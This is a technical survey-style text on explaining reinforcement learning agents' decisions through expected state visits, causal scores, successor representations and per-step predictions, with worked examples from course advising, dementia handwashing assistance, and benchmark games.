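A dot product can't identify which transition probabilities caused an action to be chosen, because it takes them as given and shows only the resulting visits. MeanRESP can also identify causes among the variables of the current state or, with an approximate search, among future states. In one case, a robot was most likely to reach a goal worth −50, but the search found that a less likely goal worth 80 contributed more to the value of its action. Nashed and colleagues classify the methods of Khan and colleagues and of Juozapaitis and colleagues as non-causal and as explaining actions only by rewards. None of these methods, including MeanRESP, explains why an action with uncertain results had the result it did.

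The scores depend on which alternative values the designer allows. In the workshop, suppose that each chance of surviving the night can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and that the owner keeps maintaining the machine in a tie. The chance of surviving neglect scores 0.4, because two of the five values, 0.75 and 1, would make neglect better. The chance of surviving maintenance scores 0.2, because only 0 would change the action. If the designer considered any chance above 0.5 unrealistic, the score for surviving neglect would be much lower. Raising that chance to 0.5 would only produce a tie, so the action would change only if something else changed too, such as the chance of surviving maintenance falling to 0.25. The contract's reward scores 0 regardless, because no value for it would change what the owner should do today.

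Trying so many combinations takes a lot of computation. In tests on Lunar Lander, the exact algorithm's running time rose steeply with the number of variables and the number of values each could take. A version that samples combinations at random remained practical. It never reports a false cause, because it assigns a positive score only after finding a change that meets the definition, but it can miss causes if it takes too few samples.

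### How people ranked causal explanations

Nashed and colleagues tested their explanations on 189 people in the United States and Canada. The participants watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well they thought each would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four of the explanations came from the causal framework and three from older methods.

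| Rank | Explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Joint 1st | Causal, based on the current state |
| Joint 1st | Causal, based on future states |
| 3rd | Relevant variable (Elizalde and colleagues) |
| Joint 4th | Causal, based on rewards |
| Joint 4th | Causal, based on transition probabilities |
| 6th | Occupancy frequencies and rewards (Khan and colleagues) |
| 7th | Likelihood of events (Wang and colleagues, 2016) |

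The differences between these ranks were significant (p < 0.0001). When a causal method and an older method used the same kind of information, people preferred the causal explanation. But they ranked the causal explanations based on rewards below the non-causal one based on the current state, so Khan and colleagues' method probably ranked low partly because it explains actions in terms of rewards.

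The study also gave every explanation the form "The car did this because of that", to avoid favouring any method. Participants therefore saw the facts that the method of Khan and colleagues selects but not its usual templates with frequencies and comparisons, so the study did not directly test the method's statements. Participants also ranked what they thought would help, which may not be what actually helps them predict or correct the car.

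In a second study, 199 people rated only the causal explanations, half as passengers and half as drivers who could take over. The two groups rated explanations based on future states differently (p = 0.005). Their ratings of explanations based on rewards did not differ significantly (p = 0.06), but drivers seemed to ask to take over most often after reading a reward-based explanation.

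## Explanations computed for course advising and handwashing

In 2009, Khan and colleagues measured how many statements minimal sufficient explanations (MSEs) contain and how long they take to produce. They used two models, one that advises students on electives and one that guides people with dementia through washing their hands.

| | Course advising | Handwashing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | 117.4 million | 207,360 |
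| Actions | 21 | 25 |
| Horizon | 3 terms | 100 steps |
| Discount factor | None | 0.95 |
| Reward variables | 2, with 2 values each | 3, with 2, 2 and 15 values |
| Source of the probabilities | Records of 14,000 students | Set by hand |
| Starting states tested | 182 | 382 |

The state in course advising records the student's course grades, grade average, number of courses completed, areas covered and terms left. Khan and colleagues had set the probabilities by hand for their 2008 program, but for these tests they estimated them from University of Waterloo records. Students take only six electives in the three terms and must pass six, so a student who fails one can no longer meet the requirement.

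The handwashing model comes from a system that Hoey, von Bertoldi and colleagues described in 2007 in *Assisting Persons with Dementia during Handwashing*. A camera above the sink tracks the person's hands and the towel. At each step the program does nothing, plays a prompt such as "Use the soap now", or calls a caregiver. Finishing the task earns a large reward. Each prompt carries a penalty, which is larger for more specific prompts because they can make people feel less independent. The penalty for calling a caregiver is very large if the person is aware of the task or responds to prompts. Khan and colleagues intended their explanations for a caregiver or nurse who wants to check the program's prompts, not for the person at the sink.

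### How many statements the explanations needed

The table shows how many starting states had an MSE of each size. The ratio is the second-best action's value divided by the best action's value, given as a mean and standard deviation.

| Statements | Course advising: states | Ratio | Handwashing: states | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 134 | 0.46 ± 0.41 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 0.81 ± 0.24 | 142 | 0.51 ± 0.22 |
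| 3 | 0 | – | 94 | 0.62 ± 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 119 | 0.68 ± 0.04 |
| 5 | – | – | 2 | 0.61 ± 0.15 |
| 6 | – | – | 25 | 0.69 ± 0.05 |

In course advising, two statements are always enough unless actions tie, so the zeros there are not really a finding. The test did show that one statement was enough in 74% of the states.

Handwashing is a harder test, with 19 reward values, 16 of which could need a statement. No explanation had more than six statements, and the average was 3.1. This is good evidence that explanations can stay short when one objective has many possible values, but weak evidence about models with many separate objectives, since this one has only three. A caregiver who has to judge a prompt on the spot may also find six statements too many.

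Khan and colleagues expected longer explanations where the runner-up is nearly as good as the best action. They conclude that the results match this expectation, and the averages mostly do. In handwashing, the average ratio rises from 0.51 for explanations with two statements to 0.68 for those with four. It then falls to 0.61 for five, but only two states needed five statements, and given the standard deviation, their ratios were probably about 0.5 and 0.7. The comparison between four and six statements is more informative because it covers 144 states, and the ratio hardly changes between them.

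The number of statements does not reliably show how close the choice was in an individual state. In course advising, the mean and standard deviation for one-statement explanations imply that the runner-up was worth more than 80% of the best action in some of those states. This can easily happen once a student has failed an elective, because only the reward for covering three areas is left. One statement then accounts for the whole value and is sufficient however close the runner-up comes.

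The 48 states with two statements must have been a mixture of states with ratios near 0.5 and states with ratios near 1. If the lowest rewards are 0, the larger of two contributions is at least half the total, so one statement is always enough when the ratio is below 0.5. The 48 ratios therefore lie between 0.5 and 1. Numbers in that range with a mean of 0.81 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.24, and the reported standard deviation is close enough to that limit that most of the ratios must be near 0.5 or near 1. Roughly 30 of the 48 would then be near 1, which means the two best pairs of courses were almost equally good in those states. A student would probably like to know that, but none of the three templates can express it.

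Comparing the two models shows the same problem. An average ratio of 0.81 goes with two statements in course advising, while 0.69 goes with six in handwashing. The number of statements also depends on how the best action's value is divided among the rewards. And the ratio itself depends on where the reward scale starts. In the earlier example with values of 162 and 93, doubling the rewards and adding 10 raises the ratio from 0.57 to 0.60 without changing the MSE. (Khan and colleagues mention normalised values, but they don't explain how they normalised them.)

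### Run times and decision diagrams

On a 1.66 GHz laptop with 1 GB of memory, the program took about 1 second to explain a course recommendation and 4 seconds to explain a handwashing prompt. These times don't include solving the model, because Khan and colleagues had already computed the optimal policy and the second-best action. They don't report how long that took. Boger, Poupart and colleagues needed 64 minutes to solve an earlier handwashing MDP with about 25 million states (*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, 2005). Users don't wait for the model to be solved, since the policy is ready before they ask for an explanation. But a designer who changes a probability has to solve the model again before she can see the new explanation.

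The program uses algebraic decision diagrams because solving the occupancy equation state by state would be infeasible with 117.4 million states. A decision diagram is like a flow chart in which each node tests one state variable and each branch leads to another node or to a final number. The diagram stores identical parts only once.

For example, the diagram for the six-course reward tests whether it is the end of the third term and, if so, whether the student has completed six courses. The reward is 100 if both are true and 0 otherwise, which covers all 117.4 million states. The program also stores probabilities and frequencies as diagrams. To move forward one step, it multiplies whole diagrams together and sums out one variable at a time, so it never has to list the states.

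The space this saves depends on how many different numbers a diagram has to hold. Boger and colleagues' optimal policy fitted into a diagram with 3,284 internal nodes and 18 leaves, because many states share the same action. The optimal values for the same states needed 139,443 nodes and 106,328 leaves. Visit frequencies can also take many different values, so they may not always compress well. Khan reports that the running time can often grow more slowly than the number of states, but the worst case is cubic.

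Khan and colleagues attribute the faster result for course advising to its simpler rewards. Its shorter horizon probably also helped, because the program steps forward only three times for course advising, compared with up to 100 times for handwashing.

Neither short explanations nor quickly computed ones are evidence that a model is correct. If the records had overstated every student's chance of passing, the program would have produced explanations just as quickly, and they could have been just as short.

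### Reading the two published examples

In the course advising domain, the published explanation for recommending cs343 and cs448 is a single statement that gives an 86% chance of completing six courses.

A designer who knows the program's rules can infer more. Suppose each requirement is worth 100, as in the slides by Poupart and colleagues. One statement is sufficient, so every other pair must be worth less than 86. The program used "as often as any other" instead of the stronger template, so some other pair must lead to six courses more than 0.43 times. That pair must cover three areas less than 0.43 times, or it would be worth more than 86. The student sees none of this, nor how likely the recommended pair is to cover the areas.

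The handwashing example recommends doing nothing for now and gives two reasons:

- Doing nothing leads to washed, dry hands about 0.71 times, more often than any other action.
- Doing nothing leads to a step without a prompt about 12.71 times, as often as any other action.

A caregiver could easily take 12.71 to mean that the program expects to stay silent for about 13 steps. But the figure is discounted, and the hundredth step counts as less than 0.01. All 100 steps together count as

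$$\frac{1 - 0.95^{100}}{1 - 0.95} \approx 19.88$$

so 12.71 is about 64% of the possible total. It doesn't follow that 64 of the 100 steps pass without a prompt, because early steps count for more. If the program stayed silent at first and then prompted at every step, about 20 silent steps would be enough to reach 12.71. If all the prompts came first, about 91 silent steps would be needed. The same figure is therefore compatible with a person who needs almost constant prompting later on and with one who needs only about nine prompts at the start.

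The caregiver also cannot convert the figure into minutes, because steps have no fixed length. In the system that Hoey and colleagues built, a new step begins when the program's estimate of the situation changes significantly or when the person has done the same thing for a long time. Up to 1 of the 12.71 is just the recommendation itself, since doing nothing now counts as a step without a prompt.

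The figure of 0.71 is discounted too. If the model counts the finished task once, 0.71 could mean a 71% chance of finishing immediately, but it could also mean that the person is certain to finish in about seven steps. A caregiver who read it as a 29% risk of failure might step in when there was no need. (If the model instead counts every step after the hands are clean, 0.71 is a very small part of 19.88 and would suggest a late or unlikely finish. Khan and colleagues don't specify which it is.)

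The comparison in the first statement is also surprising. The program uses "more often than any other" to mean at least twice as often, and a single unnecessary prompt is unlikely to halve the chance of clean hands unless it badly distracts the person. The more likely reason is that the 2009 paper compares actions by assuming a permanent departure from the policy. The statement may therefore compare doing nothing with prompting repeatedly, while the caregiver probably wants to know about one prompt now.

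Khan and colleagues recognise that discounted frequencies may look unintuitive, especially if the designer added the discount only for computational convenience, and suggest that users may have to be told about the discount. Their slides list explaining the discount factor as future work. Printing the expected number of steps without discounting beside each frequency would probably be more helpful. The program could compute this number by running the same recurrence for 100 steps with a discount factor of 1, while still using the discounted frequencies to select the statements.

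### Assuming that every state is visible

The original handwashing model is a partially observable MDP because the program can't directly observe how severe the person's dementia is, whether she is aware of what she is doing, or which prompts she responds to. It also has to guess her current activity from video. Khan and colleagues turned this model into an ordinary MDP by assuming that the program can observe all of these variables.

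The handwashing program can't always tell what a person is doing. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) reports an eight-week trial with six people in a care home. A human watched the recordings and could name the person's activity at 2,364 steps. The program's best guess matched the human's judgement at 65% of those steps.

The assumption also changes how well the policy appears to work. In the 2007 simulations, a policy with access to the true state earned an average reward of 8.5, which Hoey and colleagues call an upper bound that may never be achievable. A policy designed for hidden states earned 6.0. Selecting the most likely state and then following the policy for visible states earned 4.7, which was not significantly different from 6.0. The frequencies of 0.71 and 12.71 are therefore forecasts for a program that always has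 correct information about the person's condition, and a real device following the same policy would probably do worse.

When some states are hidden, an action may be best because it provides information, a reason that visit frequencies don't show. If the program can't tell what state the person is in, the best policy may be to wait and see what she does before choosing a later prompt. The converted model has no hidden states, so "do nothing" can never be best for this reason. The published example explains a "do nothing" action, and a caregiver using the real device might need to be told that the program is waiting for more information.

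Khan and colleagues left partially observable models for future work. In their shorter account of the method, they note that it is not obvious how to explain an action by the frequency of visits to states that nobody can observe directly.

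## Recording expected visits in agents that learn by trial and error

The programs for course advising and handwashing could compute visit frequencies because they had a complete model. Many agents don't have one. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, observes the states and rewards that follow, and adjusts its estimates of the action values. A common method is Q-learning. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving the reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent makes the update

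$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha \left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far each new experience moves the estimate. Training gives the agent a table of action values, which is enough to choose actions, but Q-learning never estimates the transition probabilities needed to solve the occupancy equation.

### Learning visits in the same way as values

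The occupancy frequencies for different starting states satisfy an equation of the same form as Bellman's equation for state values, so an agent can learn both with the same kind of update. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor representation, a table in which each row lists the occupancy frequencies of all states from one starting state under a fixed policy. For constant maintenance in the workshop, the row for "working" contains 4/3 and 2/3, and the row for "broken" contains 0 and 2. Multiplying the entries in each row by the corresponding rewards, 3 and 0, and adding the results gives the state values, 4 and 0.

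Dayan wanted to help agents generalise better, not to explain their actions. He argued that, for generalisation, two states are alike if similar states follow them.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from visits to arbitrary features. If the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$, then

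$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \psi^\pi(s, a) \cdot w$$

where $\psi^\pi(s, a)$ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. With one feature per transition, equal to 1 when the transition occurs and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ counts visits again. Barreto and colleagues wanted agents to reuse what they had learned when the rewards change. For instance, a manufacturer's prices may vary while its production line stays the same.

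They also point out that an agent needs no more features than there are transitions with a nonzero reward. This could save a lot of memory in explanations, because a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) only needs the frequency of each value of each reward variable. For course advising, that is four numbers per state and action, although the model has 117.4 million states. However, the designer has to choose the scenarios before training starts.

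### Why the action values are not enough

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that no general method can work out an ordinary agent's expected visits from its action values after training, though this would be more convenient than recording the visits during training. The proof relies on a case with several optimal policies.

The workshop can be such a case. Suppose the owner can maintain the machine with oil or grease, and the state records which she used last. Either way, the machine survives the night with probability 0.5, and a working machine earns 3. Both kinds of maintenance are therefore worth 4 in both working states. If the machine starts out oiled, an agent that always uses oil will have 4/3 visits to "oiled" and none to "greased", while an agent that always uses grease will have 1 visit to "oiled" and 1/3 to "greased". Both agents have the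 same table of action values, so any method that uses only this table must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where one reviewer objected that a counterexample shows only that recovery is sometimes impossible, not that it always is. The objection is correct. In the original workshop, with two states, the frequencies must add up to 2 and their dot product with the rewards must be 4, so the only solution is 4/3 and 2/3. Recovery can also fail without ties. If three states are worth 4, 2 and 0, an expected next value of 2 could mean that the agent is certain to reach the middle state or has an even chance of reaching the best or the worst.

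The proof doesn't rule out methods that use other information. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) watch an agent act, count how often it takes each action in each state, and record what happens next. This requires no access to the agent's values or rewards, so it works even if the developer keeps the agent's internals secret. The resulting graph describes what the agent does, which may differ from the outcomes its action values are based on.

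### Updating a belief map alongside the action values

Yau and colleagues solve the problem by recording expected visits during training. The agent keeps a belief map $H(s, a)$ for every state and action, with one entry for each state-action pair that could follow. Whenever it updates an action value, it also makes the update

$$H(s, a) \leftarrow H(s, a) + \alpha \left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s', a^*) - H(s, a)\right]$$

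Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map that is 1 at the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in $s'$. This is the Q-learning update with a count of one visit in place of the reward.

Suppose an agent learns to run the workshop with $\alpha = 0.5$, and maintains the machine on its first two days.

| Day | Result | Action value of maintaining | Working days in its map | Broken days in its map |
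| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Machine survives | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Machine breaks | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

In every row, the action value is 3 times the number of working days. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that the map and the action values always agree in this way. Let $R$ be the list of rewards for all state-action pairs. At the start, every map and every action value is 0, so $H(s, a) \cdot R = Q(s, a)$ for every pair. If this is true before an update, the new map satisfies

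$$\left[(1-\alpha) H(s, a) + \alpha \left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s', a^*)\right)\right] \cdot R = (1-\alpha) Q(s, a) + \alpha \left(r + \gamma Q(s', a^*)\right)$$

The right-hand side is the new action value from Q-learning. No other pair changes, so the equality still holds for every pair. One line of the published proof leaves out the $\gamma$, but the result is correct. The paper also proves this for Monte Carlo methods, which learn from whole runs, and for double Q-learning, which keeps two tables of action values and so needs two sets of maps.

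The proof requires that each state-action pair have a fixed reward and that the maps and values agree at the start. They would disagree if a designer initialized the action values with potentials, as an alternative to reward shaping, but left the maps at 0. The discrepancy would then shrink as the agent learned.

Yau and colleagues also checked the equality numerically, but this is a weak test of a map. In their cart pole problem, the agent earns 1 for every step before it fails, so any map with the right total number of steps would pass, even if it put all the visits in the wrong states. A better reason to trust the maps is that their update doesn't involve the rewards, so the equality would hold for any rewards. If we choose a reward of 1 for a single state-action pair and 0 for all others, the map's entry for that pair equals what Q-learning would have estimated with these rewards, given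 the same experience and the same choices of $a^*$.

### Agreement with the agent and agreement with the world

After two days in the workshop, the agent's map for maintaining the machine records 0.75 expected working days and no broken days, although the machine has just broken. The correct figures are 4/3 and 2/3. The map matches the agent's action value of 2.25 exactly, but neither is an accurate prediction. The agent has not yet experienced what follows a breakdown, so its map for a broken machine is empty.

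You can detect this from the total, since the entries should add up to 2. (If runs can end early, nobody knows the right total in advance.) But a correct total wouldn't prove the map was right. If the machine happened to survive every night of training, the map would approach 2 working days and no broken days.

Whether such a map is defective depends on what someone wants to know. An owner deciding whether to accept next week's orders needs a forecast, and this map would mislead her. A designer who wants to know why the agent chose an action needs the figures behind its action value, including the wrong ones, because a more accurate forecast would not show her the agent's mistake. If she also has a simulator, she can find the states the agent has misjudged by comparing the simulated visits with the map. Yau and colleagues illustrate this with an under-trained blackjack agent whose map differs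 from what would happen in the game.

The NeurIPS reviewers weren't fully convinced that this matters in practice. One asked what the maps add beyond simulating the agent, which is fairly easy. After reading the response from Yau and colleagues, the reviewer accepted that the two can differ in engineered cases, but wanted evidence from realistic ones. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) made the same criticism. Another reviewer asked how anyone could show that a map was wrong, and suggested building an agent with a known goal or using a map to change an agent's behaviour. A third asked who the explanations were for and whether they helped those people. The published experiments don't settle any of these questions.

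### Blackjack, cart pole and taxi

Blackjack was the simplest of the three test problems. The agent trained on 500,000 games, in which it could take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"). Because the dealer's hand makes the result of sticking uncertain, Yau and colleagues added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing, each with a fixed reward. For a player with 10 points against a dealer showing 7, the map for hitting covers mostly high totals and peaks at 20. They infer that the agent would keep hitting until its total was high enough. The peak makes sense because face cards count as 10.

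In cart pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues divided the possible positions, angles and speeds into 162 cells. The agent's maps didn't match a simulated run. They attribute this to the cells. The simulation always unfolds the same way from an exact starting position, but the agent observes only which cell it is in, and small differences within a cell can lead to very different futures. So a mismatch with one simulated run needn't mean the map is wrong, and a designer should simulate many starting positions from the same cell before concluding that it is.

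*Supplementary Materials for 'What Did You Think Would Happen?'* (2020) compares maps of expected visits for pushing left and pushing right in state 79, using two cart pole agents. For the agent trained by Q-learning, pushing right leads to states with a risk of failure, while pushing left keeps the cart near the middle. For the agent trained by a Monte Carlo method, pushing left risks the edges and pushing right is more stable. Both agents' maps could be correct, since each agent follows its own policy after the push. But if opposite explanations can both sound sensible, a map's plausibility is poor evidence that it is correct.

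In the taxi problem, an agent drives around a grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off, losing 1 for each move and earning 20 for the delivery. In one state, an agent that stored its action values in a table had a value of 7.7147 for moving east and 7.0777 for moving south. The maps showed two different routes, which Yau and colleagues describe as equally good. With a discount factor of 0.9, five moves followed by a delivery are worth exactly 7.7147. (The supplement gives this discount factor, but the paper gives 1.) If the southern route is just as short, its value should also be 7.7147, and the agent's lower value is probably due to having tried that route less often.

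An agent that used deep neural networks, without discounting, came closer to a tie. Its action values were 14.9908 for moving south and 14.9858 for moving west. Five moves and a delivery are worth $20 - 5 = 15$, so both routes were probably equally short. The difference of 0.005 is smaller than the error in either value, so it would be a mistake to look for a reason behind it. It is more useful to tell a passenger that the taxi can take either of two equally good routes, which the maps show but the action values don't.

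In another state, labelled "bounce back" in the supplement, the same agent's values were 17.9323 for south and 15.9981 for west. The gap of about 2 is consistent with a taxi moving west and then having to return.

The deep agent's comparisons were fuzzier than those from the table, although Yau and colleagues found them similar overall. The consistency proof doesn't apply to the deep agent. Separate networks estimate the action values and the maps, and they don't agree at first because both start with random weights. A fuzzy map could mean that several routes are possible or that the network estimating it is inaccurate. Yau and colleagues warn that an incorrect map could lead people to make unnecessary or harmful corrections to an agent.

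Networks can also overestimate visits in unfamiliar situations. In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) trained a successor representation on expert demonstrations and used the size of its predictions as a reward for copying the expert. Adding even a lot of noise to demonstrations of a robot-hand task lowered the reward only modestly. The same noise lowered it much more steeply after they had trained the network to give lower rewards to slightly altered examples. Overestimates could affect contrastive explanations in particular, because the user may ask about an action that the agent has rarely tried.

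### The memory cost of the maps

The agent needs a belief map for every state-action pair, and each map has an entry for every pair, so the total number of entries is the square of the number of action values. Cart pole has 324 action values and 104,976 map entries. The taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, which gives 3,000 action values and 9 million entries. The handwashing model would need about 27 trillion entries.

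One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out this drawback and asked for a test on a larger problem. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best on small problems that are easy to visualise. For larger ones, they suggest, but didn't test, recording a limited set of concepts that people understand, such as whether a chess piece is pinned. The agent could then explain a move by saying that it leads to a pinned knight later.

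### Computing action values from predicted features

If a separate deep network predicts the belief maps, its predictions can be wrong without affecting the agent's actions. Lin and colleagues avoid this with embedded self-prediction, in which the agent computes its action values from the same predictions that appear in the explanation. The designer supplies features, such as fuel use or a safe landing. One network predicts their expected discounted totals, $x(s, a)$, under the agent's policy, and another, $C$, converts these totals into the action value $Q(s, a) = C(x(s, a))$.

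If $C$ is a weighted sum, the explanation is a dot product again. If it isn't, the features no longer have fixed weights. Lin and colleagues then use integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. To compare actions $a$ and $b$, they move in a straight line from the predictions for $b$ to those for $a$, and average the effect of each feature along the way:

$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\left(x_b + t(x_a - x_b)\right) dt$$

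The contributions $\theta_i (x_{a,i} - x_{b,i})$ add up exactly to the difference between the two action values.

In the earlier example, pair A leads to six courses 0.9 times and to three areas 0.5 times on average. For pair B, these numbers are 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose an agent has learned to value a pair at 100 times the product of its two numbers, so that a student gains little from meeting one requirement without the other. A is then worth 45 and B is worth 42. Halfway between the pairs, the frequencies are 0.75 for courses and 0.6 for areas, which gives courses a weight of $100 \times 0.6 = 60$ and areas a weight of $100 \times 0.75 = 75$. Courses therefore contribute $60 \times 0.3 = 18$ in favour of A, and areas contribute $75 \times (-0.2) = -15$. The sum is 3, which equals the difference in value between A and B.

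The contributions depend partly on choosing a straight line. Changing the courses first and then the areas would give 21 and −18, which also add up to 3. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if it accounts for the whole difference, but many explanations can do that.

Training is harder because the policy and the predictions depend on each other. For a version that uses tables, Lin and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an optimal one and the predictions come as close as desired to the correct values. They assume that the features are informative enough and that the agent's target values stay fixed for long enough between updates. They don't know whether the result also holds when the targets change at every step.

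Lin and colleagues found that agents with the extra structure ended up performing as well as ordinary ones in ten training runs each on Lunar Lander and cart pole. In Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent. They also tested the predictions directly against simulated runs, and the errors were small by the end of training.

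The explanations exposed two flaws. A cart pole agent near the right edge of the track correctly moved left, mainly because of its position. In the mirror image of the same state, it moved left again, towards the nearby edge, because it gave the pole's angle too much weight. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agent had rarely been in such states during training.

In Tug of War, an agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it didn't defend its bottom base. It predicted that another action would protect the base, but gave more weight to the damage it expected to inflict in the top lane. In both cases, the explanation pointed to the weight of a feature as the problem, which a belief map couldn't have done because it contains only expected visits.

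The method depends on someone supplying meaningful features. Lin and colleagues argue that this is often worth the effort, and that many applications already have suitable features. They left tests with users to future work.

### Predicting outcomes step by step

All these predictions add up future visits or features over time, so they don't show when anything will happen. A caregiver therefore couldn't tell whether 12.71 discounted steps without a prompt meant early or late silence. Saulières's survey includes a method by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew that gives the probability of success as an explanation, but this doesn't show timing either. Several recent methods keep the time steps separate.

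In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) have the agent predict each of its next $N$ rewards and the total of all later rewards. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up is worth 3.26 and flying down 3.52. The separate predictions are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down. These predictions show that the undiscounted rewards are equal and that the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner.

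Towers and colleagues found that the agent has to learn each prediction separately. When they trained only the sum of the predictions, the individual predictions didn't converge to the right values, presumably because different lists of rewards can have the same sum.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari video games. The new agents approached or exceeded the original scores but ran about 10% fewer steps per second. In Space Invaders, one agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot an alien. In Seaquest, firing immediately brought a reward slightly sooner than waiting, with no difference afterwards. They compared the summed values with those of the original agents, but judged the timing of individual rewards from plots.

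Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict the probability of an event at each future step. The discounted sum of these probabilities is the event's occupancy frequency. In the workshop, the chance that the machine works on successive mornings is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on if the owner always maintains it, and 1, 0.25, 0.125 and so on if the owner neglects it today. The owner could understand these numbers without knowing about discounting.

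To learn the expected visits at each step, the agent estimates the total up to each horizon and subtracts the total for the horizon one step shorter. This lets it learn about actions that its policy wouldn't choose, which is necessary for contrastive explanations. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the agent stores them in tables and keeps trying every action in every state.

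One test of the method used a taxi that consumes fuel and can get stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger after four or five steps and deliver them after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and deliver the passenger after about step 23. The predictions for 10 units also showed a possible failure at step 10. A designer who found this risk too high could increase the penalty for running out of fuel.

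The test problem was small enough for Ruggeri and colleagues to compute the exact probabilities. The average squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest error for each event, averaged over ten training runs, was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions that the policy chose and between 0.21 and 0.78 for other actions. An average over many steps can be very low because most events are very unlikely at most steps, so a user who asks about a rejected action could still get a badly wrong answer. Most of the errors were underestimates, which Ruggeri and colleagues attribute partly to starting all the estimates at 0. The workshop agent's map was too low after two days for the same reason.

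Even exact probabilities for each step don't show how events at different steps are related. In the example of the two rented machines, suppose the one that is certain to work on exactly one of the two days is equally likely to work on either. It then has a 0.5 chance of working on each day, and so does the machine that works on both days or neither. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) samples a tree of the trajectories that a policy may produce, which could distinguish the two machines. Its authors plan to study whether the trees help people make decisions.

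## Using a rejected explanation to find errors in the model

A minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) takes the model's probabilities and rewards as given, so it can't justify them. Khan and colleagues argue that someone needs to check the transition and reward functions, but that experts needn't check how a program computes a policy, because the theory behind it is well established. An MSE picks out the few parts of the model that matter for one recommendation, and an expert can judge whether they look right.

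### What an objection can reveal

The workshop owner reads that maintenance leads to a working machine about 1.33 times. Suppose a mechanic objects that maintained machines of this type survive four nights out of five. With a survival probability of 0.8, the frequency would be $1/(1 - 0.5 \times 0.8)$, or about 1.67. The designer can trace the difference to one transition probability, which the model sets at 0.5.

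The source of an error is harder to find in a larger model. The frequency of completing six courses depends on many pass rates and on which courses the policy recommends later, and those recommendations depend on the rewards. If the frequency looks too low, the pass rates may be wrong, or the reward for covering three areas may be so high that the policy favors it over completing six courses. To tell which is wrong, the designer can compute the frequency for a fixed plan that the expert would follow. Rewards don't affect that calculation, so if the figure still looks wrong, the error is in the transition probabilities.

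If the expert objects to a state on the list, the rewards are the more likely source of the error. For example, if an owner reads about days with a service contract and replies that the contract is worthless to her, its reward should be 0. A mistaken reward is harder to notice when it is for something she values only as a step towards something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that confusing means with ends even slightly can lead to severe misalignment. The danger is greatest when an agent can't visit the highly rewarded states often but can keep returning to a state that is useful mainly for what it leads to. In an MSE, a high frequency for the useful state and a low one for the goal would be a warning sign.

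An expert's objection to an explanation is stronger evidence that the model is wrong than her approval is that the model is right. In the course example with values of 162 and 93, the MSE mentions only the three areas. If the true frequency of completing six courses were 0.07 instead of 0.67, the recommended pair would be worth 102, but the MSE would be the same, so an expert could approve it without seeing the error.

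### Turning the expert's choice into a constraint

Sometimes the expert only names the action she would have taken, which leaves it ambiguous what is wrong with the model. If the mechanic prefers neglect, the model may have left out the cost of maintenance, and neglect would be better if that cost were more than about 0.43 a day. Or the machine may survive neglect more often than it survives maintenance.

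Khan treats a rejected explanation as a sign of an error in the model, and his thesis describes a way to correct the transition probabilities automatically. *Iterative Model Refinement of Recommender MDPs Based on Expert Feedback* (Khan, Poupart and Agosta, 2013) presents the same method. The method assumes that the rewards and the discount factor are correct. In the workshop example, it would therefore change the model so that the machine survives neglect at least as often as maintenance, even if the error was the missing cost. Asking the mechanic first whether she accepts the frequencies would avoid this mistake, because if she does, the probabilities are probably fine.

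The method turns each of the expert's choices into a pair $(s, a^*)$, meaning that $a^*$ is the best action in state $s$. It then looks for transition probabilities $T$ that give the largest gap $\delta$ satisfying

$$Q(s, a^*) \ge Q(s, a) + \delta$$

for every pair and every other action $a$. If $\delta$ is 0 or more, the new model agrees with the expert everywhere.

Rewards would be much easier to fit than transition probabilities. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so each constraint would be too, whereas the chance of a sequence of events is a product of several transition probabilities. Setting every reward to 0 would satisfy all the constraints, so a designer has to add some further preference. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses the linearity to narrow down reward weights by asking people which behaviour they prefer.

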